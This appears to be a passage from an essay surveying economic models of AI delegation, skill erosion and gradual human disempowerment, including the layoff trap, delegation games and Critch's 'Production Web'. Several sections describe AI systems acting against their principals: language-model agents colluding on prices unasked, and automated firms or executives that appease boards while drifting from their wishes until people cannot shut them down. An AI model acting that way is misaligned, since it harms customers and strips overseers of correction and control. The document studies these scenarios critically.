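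Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested six remedies and found that only a tax on each automated task closes the gap. The right tax equals the loss to rivals, ℓ × (1 − 1/N), which is 0.30 in the worked case. With this tax, a firm weighs a saving of 0.70 against the tax of 0.30 and its own lost sales of 0.05, and it stops automating at 35% of its tasks.

The other remedies mostly fail because they do not change what a firm gains from automating one more task. A universal basic income raises a firm's sales by the same amount however much the firm automates. A tax on profits takes the same percentage whatever the firm does, so it does not change which choice is most profitable. Giving workers shares in the firm returns some of the lost spending, but in the worked case even giving them all of the profits would lower automation only from 65% to 61%. Retraining helps by raising η, but it would close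 the gap only if displaced workers recovered their full wages. If they moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation.

An agreement among the firms would work if all seven joined and kept to it. If only four agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would automate 50% each, while the other three stayed at 65% and benefited from the sales that the four had preserved. Each member would also gain by secretly breaking the agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that firms cannot observe each other's automation, which rules out a binding contract. A tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records, so their claim that only a tax works depends partly on who can observe automation. They also note that a tax in only one country might drive automation abroad.

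### Does the lost spending come back?

The argument's weakest assumption is that the lost wages leave the market. The money goes to the firms' owners, who save more of it than workers would. In an economy without frictions, interest rates would then fall until somebody borrowed the extra savings and spent them, perhaps on building a factory. Demand would move elsewhere rather than vanish, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede there would be no case for the tax.

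They reply that interest rates already close to zero sometimes cannot fall far enough, and that displaced workers often cannot borrow against wages they hope to earn later. They add that a maker of cheap biscuits cannot quickly switch to luxury goods when spending shifts toward them. These points are reasonable, but their game has only one period and no interest rate, so it cannot show how much they matter.

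Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, put the same externality into an economy with a central bank. If the bank does nothing, automation can cause a slump, since each firm ignores the sales that others lose when it automates. If the bank keeps everyone employed, the result is a boom. Workers receive a smaller share of output, but output grows enough for them to consume more in the medium run. The bank may have to accept higher inflation at first, and may later need to cut interest rates below zero, which it cannot do. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour. Like an automation tax, either measure makes a person cheaper relative to a machine.

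*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) also finds that automation can either raise or lower consumption when wages and returns on capital adjust freely. Consumption falls if displaced workers struggle to learn new skills, old equipment loses its value and few people own the gains. It rises if productivity grows faster and ownership is broader. A rough calculation from American data puts the current economy near the boundary between these outcomes.

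Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest a test. A technology that cuts costs normally raises profits, so a fall in profits during mass layoffs would be hard to explain without the externality they describe. They acknowledge that layoffs have not reached the necessary scale, and they call their finding a vulnerability rather than a current crisis. The layoff trap is unproven as an economic forecast, but its logic of diluted losses, the part that matters for control, is sound.

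### From lost customers to lost control

The same dilution occurs wherever firms share a loss of control, but some losses fall only on the firm that causes them. A biscuit maker that forgets how to judge suppliers, for example, pays for its own bad contracts. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which adds eroding capability to the layoff model, likewise concludes that the erosion creates no further externality, because the firm that causes it bears the loss. Managers may still neglect this loss, for instance because they expect to leave before it shows, but a tax designed to protect rivals would target the wrong problem.

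The argument for a trap over control therefore depends on what firms share, such as the pool of trained buyers. Variety in AI models is another example, because if all ten firms use agents built on the same model, one flaw can hit them all in the same week, and no firm can borrow a working purchasing office from a competitor. The public's ability to understand and regulate an industry is also shared, by many more people than those in the firms.

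In this last example, ending competition by merging the ten firms would reduce the harm they do to each other but not the harm to everyone else. A monopolist in the layoff model avoids excessive layoffs because every lost customer is its own. A monopoly biscuit maker would protect the pool of buyers for the same reason, but it would bear hardly any of the public's loss of influence and might even welcome it.

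Markets also have fewer ways to repair a loss of control than a loss of spending. Lower interest rates can restore lost spending. If experienced buyers become scarce, their wages should rise and draw in trainees, but this correction is slower because trainees need years of practice and somebody to teach them. A tax would also be harder to set. A finance ministry could estimate ℓ from wages, spending and re-employment, but nobody has a comparable figure for the control lost when a firm hands over one more decision.

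### Agents that do exactly as they are told

In the games so far, the harm is a by-product of delegating. Firms can also hurt each other through the instructions they give their agents, even if the agents follow them perfectly. Economists discovered this in the 1980s while studying why owners pay managers to pursue goals other than profit.

In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied rival firms whose owners write contracts for their managers. Sklivas independently studied the same problem. In a simple version, two firms choose how much to produce, production costs nothing, and the price is 1 minus total output. If the owners make the decisions themselves, each firm produces a third of a unit, sells it at a price of a third, and earns 0.111.

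Now one owner hires an agent and tells it to treat every unit sold as worth 0.25 more than the price. The agent therefore sells more than the owner would have. The rival knows this and cuts its own output, because the extra supply will lower the price. The agent produces 0.5, the rival produces 0.25, and the price is 0.25. The rival earns 0.0625. The delegating owner earns 0.125, which is more than it would have earned if the agent had aimed only for profit.

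The rival can do the same. When each owner chooses the best instruction given the other's, each agent produces 0.4, the price falls to 0.2, and each owner earns only 0.08.

| An owner's profit | If the rival decides for itself | If the rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Decides for itself | 0.111 | 0.0625 |
| Delegates | 0.125 | 0.08 |

Delegating is better in both columns, so both owners delegate and both earn less than if neither had. This happens even though the fit between agent and owner, which Aghion and Tirole call α, is perfect. A developer who makes agents perfectly obedient ensures that each agent serves its owner, but the owners still make each other worse off by delegating.

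Buyers benefit from this trap, since the price falls from 0.33 to 0.20. They would lose if the firms competed by setting prices instead of quantities. Sklivas found that delegation then makes firms behave more like a cartel. Each owner tells the manager to compete less aggressively, prices rise, and both owners gain. So delegation can leave the owners worse or better off, depending on how rivals respond to a more aggressive competitor.

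This tactic works only if the rival knows the agent's instructions and believes they will not change. An owner could announce aggressive instructions and then secretly withdraw them, and a software agent's instructions are easier to rewrite than a manager's contract. Delegating to an AI agent may therefore be a less credible commitment than delegating to a human manager, unless firms find a way to prove which instructions their agents are following.

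Recent work has begun to apply these ideas to AI. *AI Mediators* (2025) treats the design of an agent as a strategic choice, because how well one firm's prompt, tools and underlying AI model work depends on what its competitors have chosen. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) put language models in charge of production and investment in markets where firms compete on quantity. The agents sometimes behaved collusively, the opposite of the overproduction in the owners' trap. They did so less when some of their rivals simply played the best response to the current market. Owners may therefore get collusion they did not ask for, which leaves customers paying higher prices.

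Committing to decisions in advance can also help people cooperate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews studies in which people handed their decisions to an agent before a game began. Delegation seems to have helped partly because people could not change course midway or retaliate in anger. The review also lists unresolved problems with using AI this way, so delegation may not always help.

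A market can also settle into a pattern that nobody tests. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models an industry in which firms let AI agents choose their strategies and learn from the results. The agents' predictions become accurate for the strategies that firms use. But the agents can still be wrong about strategies that no firm tries, and their good record gives their owners little reason to check.

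### Delegating without checking

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to people who use AI in their daily work. It describes five ways of using AI. Some people treat its output as a prompt for their own thinking and accept a conclusion only once they can justify it themselves. Others develop ideas with it over several rounds. A third group has it produce the work and then audits the result. A fourth checks important work and accepts the rest unchecked. The last group accepts whatever it produces unless an error is obvious.

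People move between these habits as they gain experience. Those who care most about getting a lot done tend to drift towards accepting everything, because the output is fluent, usually good enough and tiring to check. Hila calls this throughput lock-in. More cautious people are likely to settle on checking selectively.

The dilemma arises when careful and careless users compete. Suppose two consultants write reports on carton suppliers for the same clients. If both check their AI's work, each earns 3. If only one checks, the other delivers twice as many reports and earns 4, while the careful one loses clients and earns 0. If neither checks, clients learn to distrust all such reports and each consultant earns 1. Each consultant earns more by not checking, whatever the other does. Hila gives only the order of these four payoffs, and the numbers here are invented to fit it.

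On a larger scale, Hila expects that careful users may stop checking because they cannot keep up with the majority who don't check. This "delegation lock-in" can break down once clients can no longer tell good reports from bad ones and hidden errors accumulate. Hila also considers two better outcomes. A stable minority of users might keep checking, or employers and institutions might demand audits and records of where each claim came from.

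Hila's work is a map of possibilities. It has no data on how much a consultant gains by skipping checks or how quickly clients notice, and the prisoner's dilemma follows from the assumed order of the payoffs. Its formula for lock-in even points towards a different kind of game. Hila writes the benefit of delegating as

P/C + r × n,

where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, n is the number of people who delegate and r is the benefit of doing the same as others. Quality falls once too many people delegate, because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. But if r is large, people delegate mainly because others do. A profession in which everyone still checked could then stay that way, since nobody would want to be the odd one out. The members of a prisoner's dilemma do not have that option.

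### When talking is enough

A coordination problem is a game with more than one stable outcome, in which each player wants to do what the others do. If all the players prefer the same outcome, they can reach it by promising each other to aim for it, because each wants to keep the promise if they expect the others to. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a promise to hold back doesn't restrain anyone unless somebody can enforce it.

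In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) reply to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas that the layoff problem may be of this more hopeful kind. They study local service firms, such as law practices and design studios, that all already use AI. Each firm can keep its full team of specialists or let AI replace part of it. A full team is a fixed cost but earns a better margin on each sale, so keeping one is profitable only when business is good. Business is good when other firms keep their teams, because those employees spend money locally.

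This invented example fits their basic model. A full team costs $100, and clients from outside the region spend $150 with each firm. Employees spend half their wages on local services. After paying for AI, a firm keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales if it has a full team and 50 cents if it automates. The table shows how a firm's profit depends on how much of its team the AI replaces.

| Share of the team replaced | All firms keep teams | One firm automates alone | One firm keeps its team alone | All firms automate | Kind of game |
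|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | $60 | $45 | $42 | $34 | No conflict: all keep teams |
| 55% | $60 | $55 | $38 | $41 | Coordination problem |
| 65% | $60 | $65 | $34 | $49 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 100% | $60 | $100 | $20 | $75 | No conflict among firms: all automate |

At 55%, if the other firms keep their teams, a firm earns $60 by keeping its own and $55 by automating. If the others automate, it earns $41 by automating too and $38 by keeping its team. Both outcomes are stable, but every firm prefers the one with teams. If the firms have all automated, a temporary payment from those that automate to those that keep teams can bring the teams back, and the firms will then keep them without a lasting tax. However, rebuilding teams costs money and may not be worthwhile if very few are left.

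At 65%, a firm earns more by automating whatever the others do. Each firm ends up with $49 instead of $60, and discussion won't change that unless it produces rules that somebody enforces. At 100%, firms earn more when they all automate than when none do, so they have no dispute with each other. But their former employees have lost their wages, so "no conflict" is accurate only if employees don't count as players.

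The kind of game firms face can change as AI improves. At first, they may be able to keep their teams simply by agreeing to do so. A year later the agreement may need enforcement, and later still the firms may no longer want it. Banerjee and Wang similarly argue that when AI gets better at working unattended, firms can switch to automation even though keeping their teams is still a stable outcome that would earn them more.

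Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is also easier to sustain when the same players meet repeatedly. Suppose the ten biscuit makers agree not to delegate as long as none of them does. A firm that breaks the agreement gains 0.6 for one year, but if the others respond by delegating too, it then gets −3 every year instead of 0. Any firm that cares moderately about the future would keep its word. But the threat works only if the others notice the breach and are willing to retaliate, which would destroy the pool of buyers the agreement was meant to protect. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that such threats would restrain automation, because it is hard to observe and costly to reverse. Elinor Ostrom found real communities that protect what they share through rules and monitoring as well as talk.

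People may also delegate too little. In a negotiation experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants could let an AI negotiate for them. Those who did earned an average of 0.201, while unassisted participants in the same games earned 0.218. The AI's proposals helped everyone in the game, but those who delegated gained less than those who did not. The study attributes people's reluctance to delegate mainly to their wish to decide for themselves. Delegation here has a positive externality, so taxing it would make matters worse.

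Whether delegation leads to a trap depends on facts that researchers could in principle measure: what a firm gains by delegating when its rivals don't, what it loses by holding out when they all do, and whether everyone is worse off when all firms delegate than when none do. Researchers would also have to decide whether "everyone" includes employees, customers and citizens.

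## Why lost skill can make a handover hard to reverse

A biscuit maker that regrets handing its purchasing to an AI agent can cancel the agent's permission in an afternoon, but its purchasing staff may not be able to take over if they have not negotiated a contract for years. Skill erosion is losing an ability by no longer practicing it after handing over the work. It can cause lock-in, a state that is hard to leave even for those who would prefer another.

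A firm that foresaw this might hold back from delegating. Several economic models from 2026 address whether it would, and whether the skill returns if a firm delegates and later reverses the decision.

### A loss that the chooser can see coming

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, study a worker with skill S, which is also the worker's yearly output without AI. A decision-maker chooses u, the share of the work that goes to the AI. Output is then

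(1 − u) × S + (a + b × S − g × u) × u.

The first term is what the worker still produces alone, and the second is what the AI adds. Part of the AI's contribution, a, is the same whoever uses it, and another part, b × S, depends on the user's judgement. The last number, g, accounts for each further handover being less useful, because people delegate the easiest tasks first.

Both a and b describe a way of working, so they can differ between jobs that use the same language model. When the model fills in report templates, a is high and b is low, since a senior partner gets little more out of it than a first-year associate does. In client strategy, b is high because a veteran consultant knows what to ask.

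When a worker hands over a share u of their work, their skill moves gradually towards (1 − u) times their full potential. A worker who hands over half the work therefore ends up with half the skill they could have had. In the paper's main examples, half of this change happens within 2.3 years.

Suppose full skill is 1, a, b and g are all 1, and the decision-maker discounts the future by 10% a year. The best choice is to hand over an eighth of the work. Output jumps from 1 to 1.11, but skill then declines, and output falls below 1 after about seven years and settles at 0.98. The decision-maker can foresee all of this and still prefer to adopt the AI, because the gains of the first seven years outweigh a small permanent loss that starts later.

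Caosun and Aral call this a steady-state loss. In the example, it occurs when a is between 0.75 and 1.25. The AI is not worth using below that range, and more than makes up for the lost skill above it. The loss comes from ordinary impatience. The range shrinks to nothing as the discount rate approaches zero, so someone who cared about the distant future as much as the present would not accept the loss.

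A worker who chooses to use AI is not worse off overall, even with a steady-state loss, because they could have refused it. Caosun and Aral call the loss an augmentation trap when someone else makes the choice and the worker's lifetime welfare ends up lower than it would have been without AI. A manager who expects to leave after three years might discount the future by 33% a year. The table applies the model's formulas to the same example.

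| Who chooses | Work handed over | Output at first | Output in the long run | Long-run skill | Worker's lifetime total, discounted at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| The worker | 12.5% | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 10.16 |
| The manager | 26% | 1.19 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 9.97 |

Under the manager's policy, output stays above its old level for about four and a half years, and by then the manager has probably left. The trap can also arise if the manager is patient but the worker values skill for reasons the firm ignores, such as its help in finding another job. Losing skill may hurt the firm itself, as *The Capability Transfer* argues, but the manager who decides can still leave most of the harm to the worker and the next manager.

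Novices face a bigger risk. If the AI helps unskilled workers much more than skilled ones, beginners use it heavily, learn little and then need it even more. In one of the paper's examples, workers who start with more than a third of their potential skill eventually reach all of it, while those who start with less end up with none. This threshold is higher under a more impatient manager, so the same junior buyer could become an expert under one manager and fully dependent on the AI under another.

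In this model, the worker's skill recovers once they resume unassisted practice. But if the manager's successor withdraws the AI after skill has settled at 0.74, output drops immediately from 0.93 to 0.74 and takes four and a half years to return to 0.93. A successor with the same three-year horizon has no reason to accept that loss and will leave the AI in place.

Caosun and Aral assume using AI always reduces skill on balance, although a programmer who writes less code may get better at designing systems or evaluating the AI's work. They also assume practice is enough to restore skill. But they acknowledge that apprentices need experienced teachers, and too few may remain if many firms let the same skill erode at once.

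### Knowledge that nobody is paid to maintain

People also learn from what others have worked out. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) divide the knowledge behind a good decision into general knowledge that is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge about one case, such as a patient's symptoms. In their model, specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, because a doctor who has noted every symptom still cannot treat a disease that nobody understands.

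When people work on their own cases, they also add a little to general knowledge. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug wants to fix one system, but a public note about it could help thousands of others. The engineer gains almost nothing from this wider benefit, a positive externality of effort, and so ignores it when deciding how hard to work. An AI that gives accurate advice about each person's case makes that effort less worthwhile, and people stop writing the public notes.

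General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If X is the stock that people inherit, E is what their efforts add and d is the rate of change in the world, the next generation inherits a stock given by

1/X(next) = 1/(X + E) + d.

Suppose d is 0.1 and the stock of general knowledge is 5. If people add 5, the next generation also inherits 5. If good AI advice leads people to add only 2, the next generation inherits 4.1. Effort then yields less because there is less general knowledge to combine it with, so that generation adds even less.

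Whether this decline ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The model has a collapse trap only if effort changes by more than 4% for each 1% change in its reward. A 10% fall in the reward would have to cut effort by more than a third. That is a strong response, and the analysis by Acemoglu and colleagues is purely theoretical and does not estimate whether people react that much. If they react less, better AI still shrinks the stock, but the stock can recover from any level above zero once the AI's influence is reduced.

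If people do react that strongly, the stock of knowledge has a tipping point, below which it declines to nothing instead of settling at a high level. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and past a certain accuracy the stock can't stay at a high level, so it collapses wherever it started.

Acemoglu and colleagues therefore find that long-run welfare is usually highest at an intermediate level of AI accuracy. Early improvements in accuracy help people a great deal, but later ones help less, and each further loss of general knowledge does more harm because less of it is left. A regulator could suspend AI advice until knowledge recovers and then allow it again with a permanent cap on its accuracy. This works only if the stock of knowledge is still above the tipping point that would apply without any AI, because below that point knowledge would not recover even under a total ban.

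The cap would also be hard to set. As more people share knowledge, the best accuracy approaches a fixed fraction of the accuracy that causes collapse. Where a collapse trap exists, that fraction is more than 80%, so a regulator aiming for the best result would have to set the cap close to the level that causes collapse. Each user would also prefer more accurate advice than the cap allows, since one person's effort barely affects the shared stock of knowledge.

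The basic model assumes that AI adds no general knowledge. That assumption is already wrong in games and formal mathematics, where machines can check their own results and make discoveries. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add knowledge in the model, the worst outcome is little general knowledge instead of none. Tools that help people share what they learn also make collapse less likely, and AI might be one of them.

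*The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) considers a case where the AI depends on people's skill. The AI learns from records of what workers do, whereas past machines could make a skill obsolete without needing anyone to keep practising it. When workers delegate, they mostly add records that repeat what the AI has already learned, rather than the new information that unaided work would add. Workers do not bear the harm this does to the data, so they use AI too much.

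Cai fitted the model to wage growth, job turnover and early evidence on AI use. If new workers all start with little skill, they hand over 88% of their work on average, whereas a planner who took the effect on the data into account would have them hand over 39%. The planner's economy is eventually about 12% better off, but workers produce less while they rebuild their skills, and including those years reduces the gain to about 0.3%. Leaving the trap is therefore barely worthwhile for people already in it. The planner does not try to retrain the least skilled workers, because their careers are too short.

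### A tipping point at 0.85?

The most alarming claim about irreversibility comes from Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. They describe a society by its capability H and by D, the share of tasks it delegates to AI. Both range from 0 to 1, and K is the AI's capability on the same scale. Two equations describe how H and D change:

change in H = m × (H + 0.01) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − f × H × D

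change in D = D × (1 − D) × [r × (K − H) + s × D]

In the first equation, people learn only from the share of tasks they still do, 1 − D. They learn faster if they already know something and slower as they approach mastery, and they forget faster the more they delegate. The 0.01 allows someone with no skill to start learning again. In the second equation, delegation spreads when the AI is better than people and because people copy each other. The numbers m, f, r and s set the strength of learning, forgetting, the response to better AI and copying, respectively.

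The equations have two stable states, and which one a society reaches depends on where it starts. In one, people keep their full capability and delegate nothing, which is stable as long as K is below 1. In the other, they delegate everything and have no capability left, which is stable for any K.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people with some random variation. Long-run capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90. They place the threshold at about 0.85. They name the effect after a result in ecology, in which a richer food supply can destabilise predator and prey populations.

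The figure of 0.85 depends heavily on how the simulation begins, so it is not a level of AI that is dangerous in itself. The simulated people start with a capability of 0.8 and already delegate a tenth of their tasks. With the paper's standard settings, the second equation makes such people delegate more whenever K is above 0.7. When Park and colleagues started the equations with a capability of 0.95 and delegation of 0.02, the simulated people stayed close to full capability until K reached 1.

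K is also hard to measure. Park and colleagues averaged four test scores, measured relative to human experts' scores. The average was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 two years later. If such scores were a good measure of K, professions that use these models would have passed the threshold years ago.

The data do not test the threshold either. Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate in each of four fields, including classrooms and endoscopy, from a single figure for the decline. One adjustable number can always match one observation, so these fits don't show whether the equations are right. In aviation, they treated a 38% failure rate on a pilots' test as a 38% loss of skill.

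Their larger test uses 102 national maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, the model accounts for 95% of the variation. But it uses each country's internet adoption to represent delegation, and students with internet access do not necessarily delegate their maths. The data also end just as chatbots arrived, and schools changed in many other ways as the internet spread. The test uses only the first equation, which does not contain K, so it could not detect a threshold in K. Park and colleagues concede that the scores do not establish causation and call the threshold a hypothesis.

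They also write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, but their equation contradicts this. They state in the supplement that people with no skill would need about 2,000 time units without AI to regain half their capability. Solving the equation with the same settings gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Recovery is still slower than loss, but not by enough for a decade of delegation to require centuries of practice. Someone who delegates everything loses half their skill in about 23 units, a quarter of the time it takes to regain half from nothing. Losing 99% takes about 150 units, and regaining 99% from nothing takes about 180.

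People stay dependent in this model mainly because of the second equation. While the AI is available, someone with little skill has good reason to keep delegating, so recovery starts only when somebody withholds the AI or insists on practice. When K is 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks unaided raises long-run capability from 0.16 to 0.31. The paper presents this as a 92% improvement, but it still leaves people with less than a third of their full capability. Requiring two fifths raises long-run capability to 0.53.

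### When AI leads people to learn more

Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, show that AI can also increase learning, though for an unhappy reason. They model a junior researcher who chooses between a quick project with an immediate reward and a long one with a larger, later reward. The researcher builds skill only by working without AI. Immediate rewards tempt the researcher, and resisting them takes effort. Without this temptation, access to AI could never make the researcher worse off, since they could ignore it. Caosun and Aral likewise found that workers who choose their own AI use avoid the trap.

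AI can reduce learning in three ways when a researcher faces temptation. The researcher may let the AI do the long project, or switch to a quick project and let the AI do that. The researcher may also switch to a quick project without using the AI, because knowing that the AI could deliver an instant result makes it harder to stick to the long project.

The fourth effect works in the opposite direction. Suppose success on a quick project is worth 1 and success on a long one is worth 4. An unskilled researcher succeeds half the time alone and 80% of the time with AI, while a skilled one always succeeds. Doing the long project carries a penalty of 3.6 times the square of the best immediate reward the researcher gives up.

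Without AI, an unskilled researcher gets 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 from the long project. A skilled researcher would get only 4 − 3.6 = 0.4 from it, because quick success is certain and therefore very tempting, so they would do quick projects for 1 instead. The researcher therefore prefers to stay unskilled. AI makes quick success more tempting, so staying unskilled is now worth at most 3.2 − 2.3 = 0.9. A patient researcher now prefers to become skilled and ends up with 1 instead of 1.1.

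AI has increased learning here by making it less pleasant to stay unskilled. The result also depends on skilled people doing better without AI than with it. If AI outperforms the experts in a field, people have much less reason to become experts in that field.

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, a University of Chicago working paper by Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), describes a more hopeful possibility. In its model, workers learn by doing junior tasks, and the more tasks people still do, the faster they learn. Eventually they become managers, who use their skill and the automation technology to create new tasks. Cheaper technology therefore automates junior tasks but also helps managers create more of them.

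If people learn a lot from their work, the economy can settle in either of two states. In the first, skilled managers create many new tasks, and juniors learn from them and become skilled managers. Cheaper technology speeds up this cycle. In the second, firms automate most junior work, so people become managers with little skill and create few new tasks. Cheaper technology then reduces learning further, possibly to zero. If people learn little from their work and automation gets expensive quickly as it spreads, the economy has only one stable state for each price of technology.

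Output and workers' lifetime welfare are higher in the high-learning state, but in the paper's numerical example firms' profits are nearly the same in both, so firms have little reason to push for the better one. A single firm could not bring it about, because skills in this model belong to a whole industry and a worker trained by one firm can leave for another. Afrouzi and colleagues propose taxing the profits from automation and subsidising the creation of new tasks at the same rate. A tax on all AI could backfire, because it would also discourage managers who use AI to create work. The paper compares settled states and does not show how an economy could move from the worse to the better.

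### Which skills people need to stay in control

These models measure output and welfare, and both can improve while control declines. The handovers that bring the largest gains can also be the hardest to reverse. In the example from Caosun and Aral, suppose the AI gets better until a reaches 2.75. The worker then hands over everything, output settles at 1.75, and skill falls to zero. This is a clear gain by the model's measure, since the worker alone produced only 1. But withdrawing the AI would now cut output to zero, and the worker could no longer tell whether the AI was doing the job well.

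Some lost skills hardly matter for control. Someone who has forgotten how to do long division can still decide what to calculate, notice an absurd answer and check it on a second calculator. Calculators also replace very little of what people do. Park and colleagues estimate that they cover about 1% of cognitive tasks and that AI will cover 80% in 2030, though both figures are rough guesses.

A carton buyer who forgets how to draft contracts is much like the calculator user. Forgetting how to judge a supplier is more serious, because the buyer needs that skill to set the agent's criteria, spot a bad recommendation and choose a replacement. A buyer who stops drafting could use the time to get better at judging suppliers. Park and colleagues tested this idea by giving people two skills. Those who delegated one and practised the other became slightly more capable overall, but the advantage disappeared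 once AI could do both.

Ten biscuit makers could rely on a few independent experts to keep the skill, check the firms' agents, and train new buyers if something went wrong. Those experts would need regular practice on real contracts, and each firm would prefer the others to pay for it.

Firms may also fail to notice what they are losing. Whenever Caosun and Aral's decision-maker adopts AI, output rises at first, even in the cases that end in a loss, so good results do not show that people have kept their skills. Caosun and Aral suggest regularly testing workers without AI and asking them to explain their reasoning. A biscuit maker that wants to know whether it could take back its purchasing has to let its buyers do some of it without the agent.

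## From many handovers to a loss of control by society

Ten biscuit makers that have forgotten how to do their own purchasing still answer to other people. Customers can buy different biscuits, shareholders can replace the managers, and parliaments can change the law. Society as a whole would lose control only if these checks weakened too. The argument that they would weaken relies mostly on stories and historical comparisons rather than equations.

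### Firms that mainly trade with each other

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story about a "Production Web". Software companies sell a tool that studies a firm's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the tool can direct staff without them, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, so they increasingly deal with each other. Soon a group of them in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing can supply all its own needs. These firms replace their remaining workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

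At first people benefit, because goods are cheap and plentiful. This makes it hard to bring a case against the firms, since competition law is mainly concerned with harm to consumers. Regulators cannot follow the firms' transactions, and directors no longer know whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The firms gradually use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

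Critch tells the story in several ways. In one version, machines replace engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries must follow or lose importance. Every version ends the same way because competition pushes in the same direction whoever moves first. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which will get there even if one person wanders off or somebody else takes the lead. If he is right, reforming a single firm achieves little, because a rival will take its place.

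Firms already let agents buy without approval, so the story's opening is realistic, but the self-sufficient network of automated firms is conjecture. A reader of Critch's post objected that it assumes businesses always adopt the most efficient method. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can rebel. Such friction would slow the process and give people more time to intervene, but might not stop it.

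### An automated firm still has owners

Other researchers asked Critch why the firms' owners would let this happen. An AI is aligned with someone if it does what that person wants. A fully automated biscuit maker run by an AI aligned with its shareholders could work as fast as any rival and still pay them the profits. If farmland ran short, the shareholders could tell the firm to secure some, and it would. A firm that kept producing against its owners' wishes would have a misaligned AI, and the obvious remedy would be a better AI. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) resembles Critch's story in many ways, but it explores what might happen if alignment turns out to be hard.

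Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that boards might knowingly accept less of it. Suppose a board meets its automated chief executive every week to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the machine to act without them. The machine warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to proceed because competitors have done the same. The critics answered that it is a standard example of misalignment when a machine keeps its board happy while its decisions drift away from what the board wants.

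Small losses of this kind could add up. If a firm loosens control 1,000 times, and each change preserves 99.9% of the remaining match between the firm's conduct and its owners' wishes, about 37% of the original match is left. But if the owners fully restore the match after every 100 changes, it never falls below 90%. So the disagreement is largely about whether owners would still notice the drift and be able to correct it.

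Even a firm that faithfully maximises its share price can harm its shareholders. Someone who owns shares in a company that poisons the local river may gain on the shares and still lose overall. People who own no shares depend on the law to protect them, or on the firm needing them for something.

### Needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from this need. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to keep them running. A café serves its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because some employer needs their work. A government needs taxpayers to fund it, officials to run it, and soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

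AI could remove this need. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into others, but AI could eventually do nearly all of them. The deliberate controls would then weaken as well. A strike achieves nothing if machines can do the strikers' work, and a boycott by people with little money costs a company little. Citizens may keep the vote while politicians rely on AI systems to draft and explain the laws. Where institutions already reward harmful conduct, AI may also pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

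Kulveit and colleagues show how much the economy depends on people by noting that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP and that labour's share stayed near 60% for over a century. David Duvenaud, a co-author, said in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that this kind of dependence protects people, because "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Hardly anyone disputes that the economy depends on people now, but it is harder to know how institutions will behave once it doesn't. The closest historical evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live largely on income such as oil revenue. They need less tax from their citizens and tend to give them less say. Kulveit and colleagues contrast them with South Korea and Taiwan, where they believe investment in education helped bring about democracy within two generations.

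The comparison with oil states could overstate or understate the risk. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and remained one, so established institutions can survive even when a government doesn't depend on its citizens for money. But every oil state still needs people to staff its police and army. A government with automated forces would be free of that constraint, which has limited even the worst dictatorships. No such government has existed, so nobody knows how it would treat its citizens.

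### How one loss could lead to another

If machines replaced workers, the state could protect people's incomes, and public opinion could restrain both companies and the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence companies, the state and the public have on one another can also be harmful. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes, and firms that profit from automation have reason to do the same.

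A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. Suppose the government taxes automated firms and pays everybody an income. People can live well, but they now depend on the government for money, and it no longer depends on them for tax revenue. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests that the government could instead give everyone some capital, require them to invest it and let them spend only the interest. Their incomes would then not depend on a new political decision every year. But they would still need the state to enforce their property rights, and would need this more than workers do. A worker who loses all their savings can earn more, but someone who lives on investments may have no other income.

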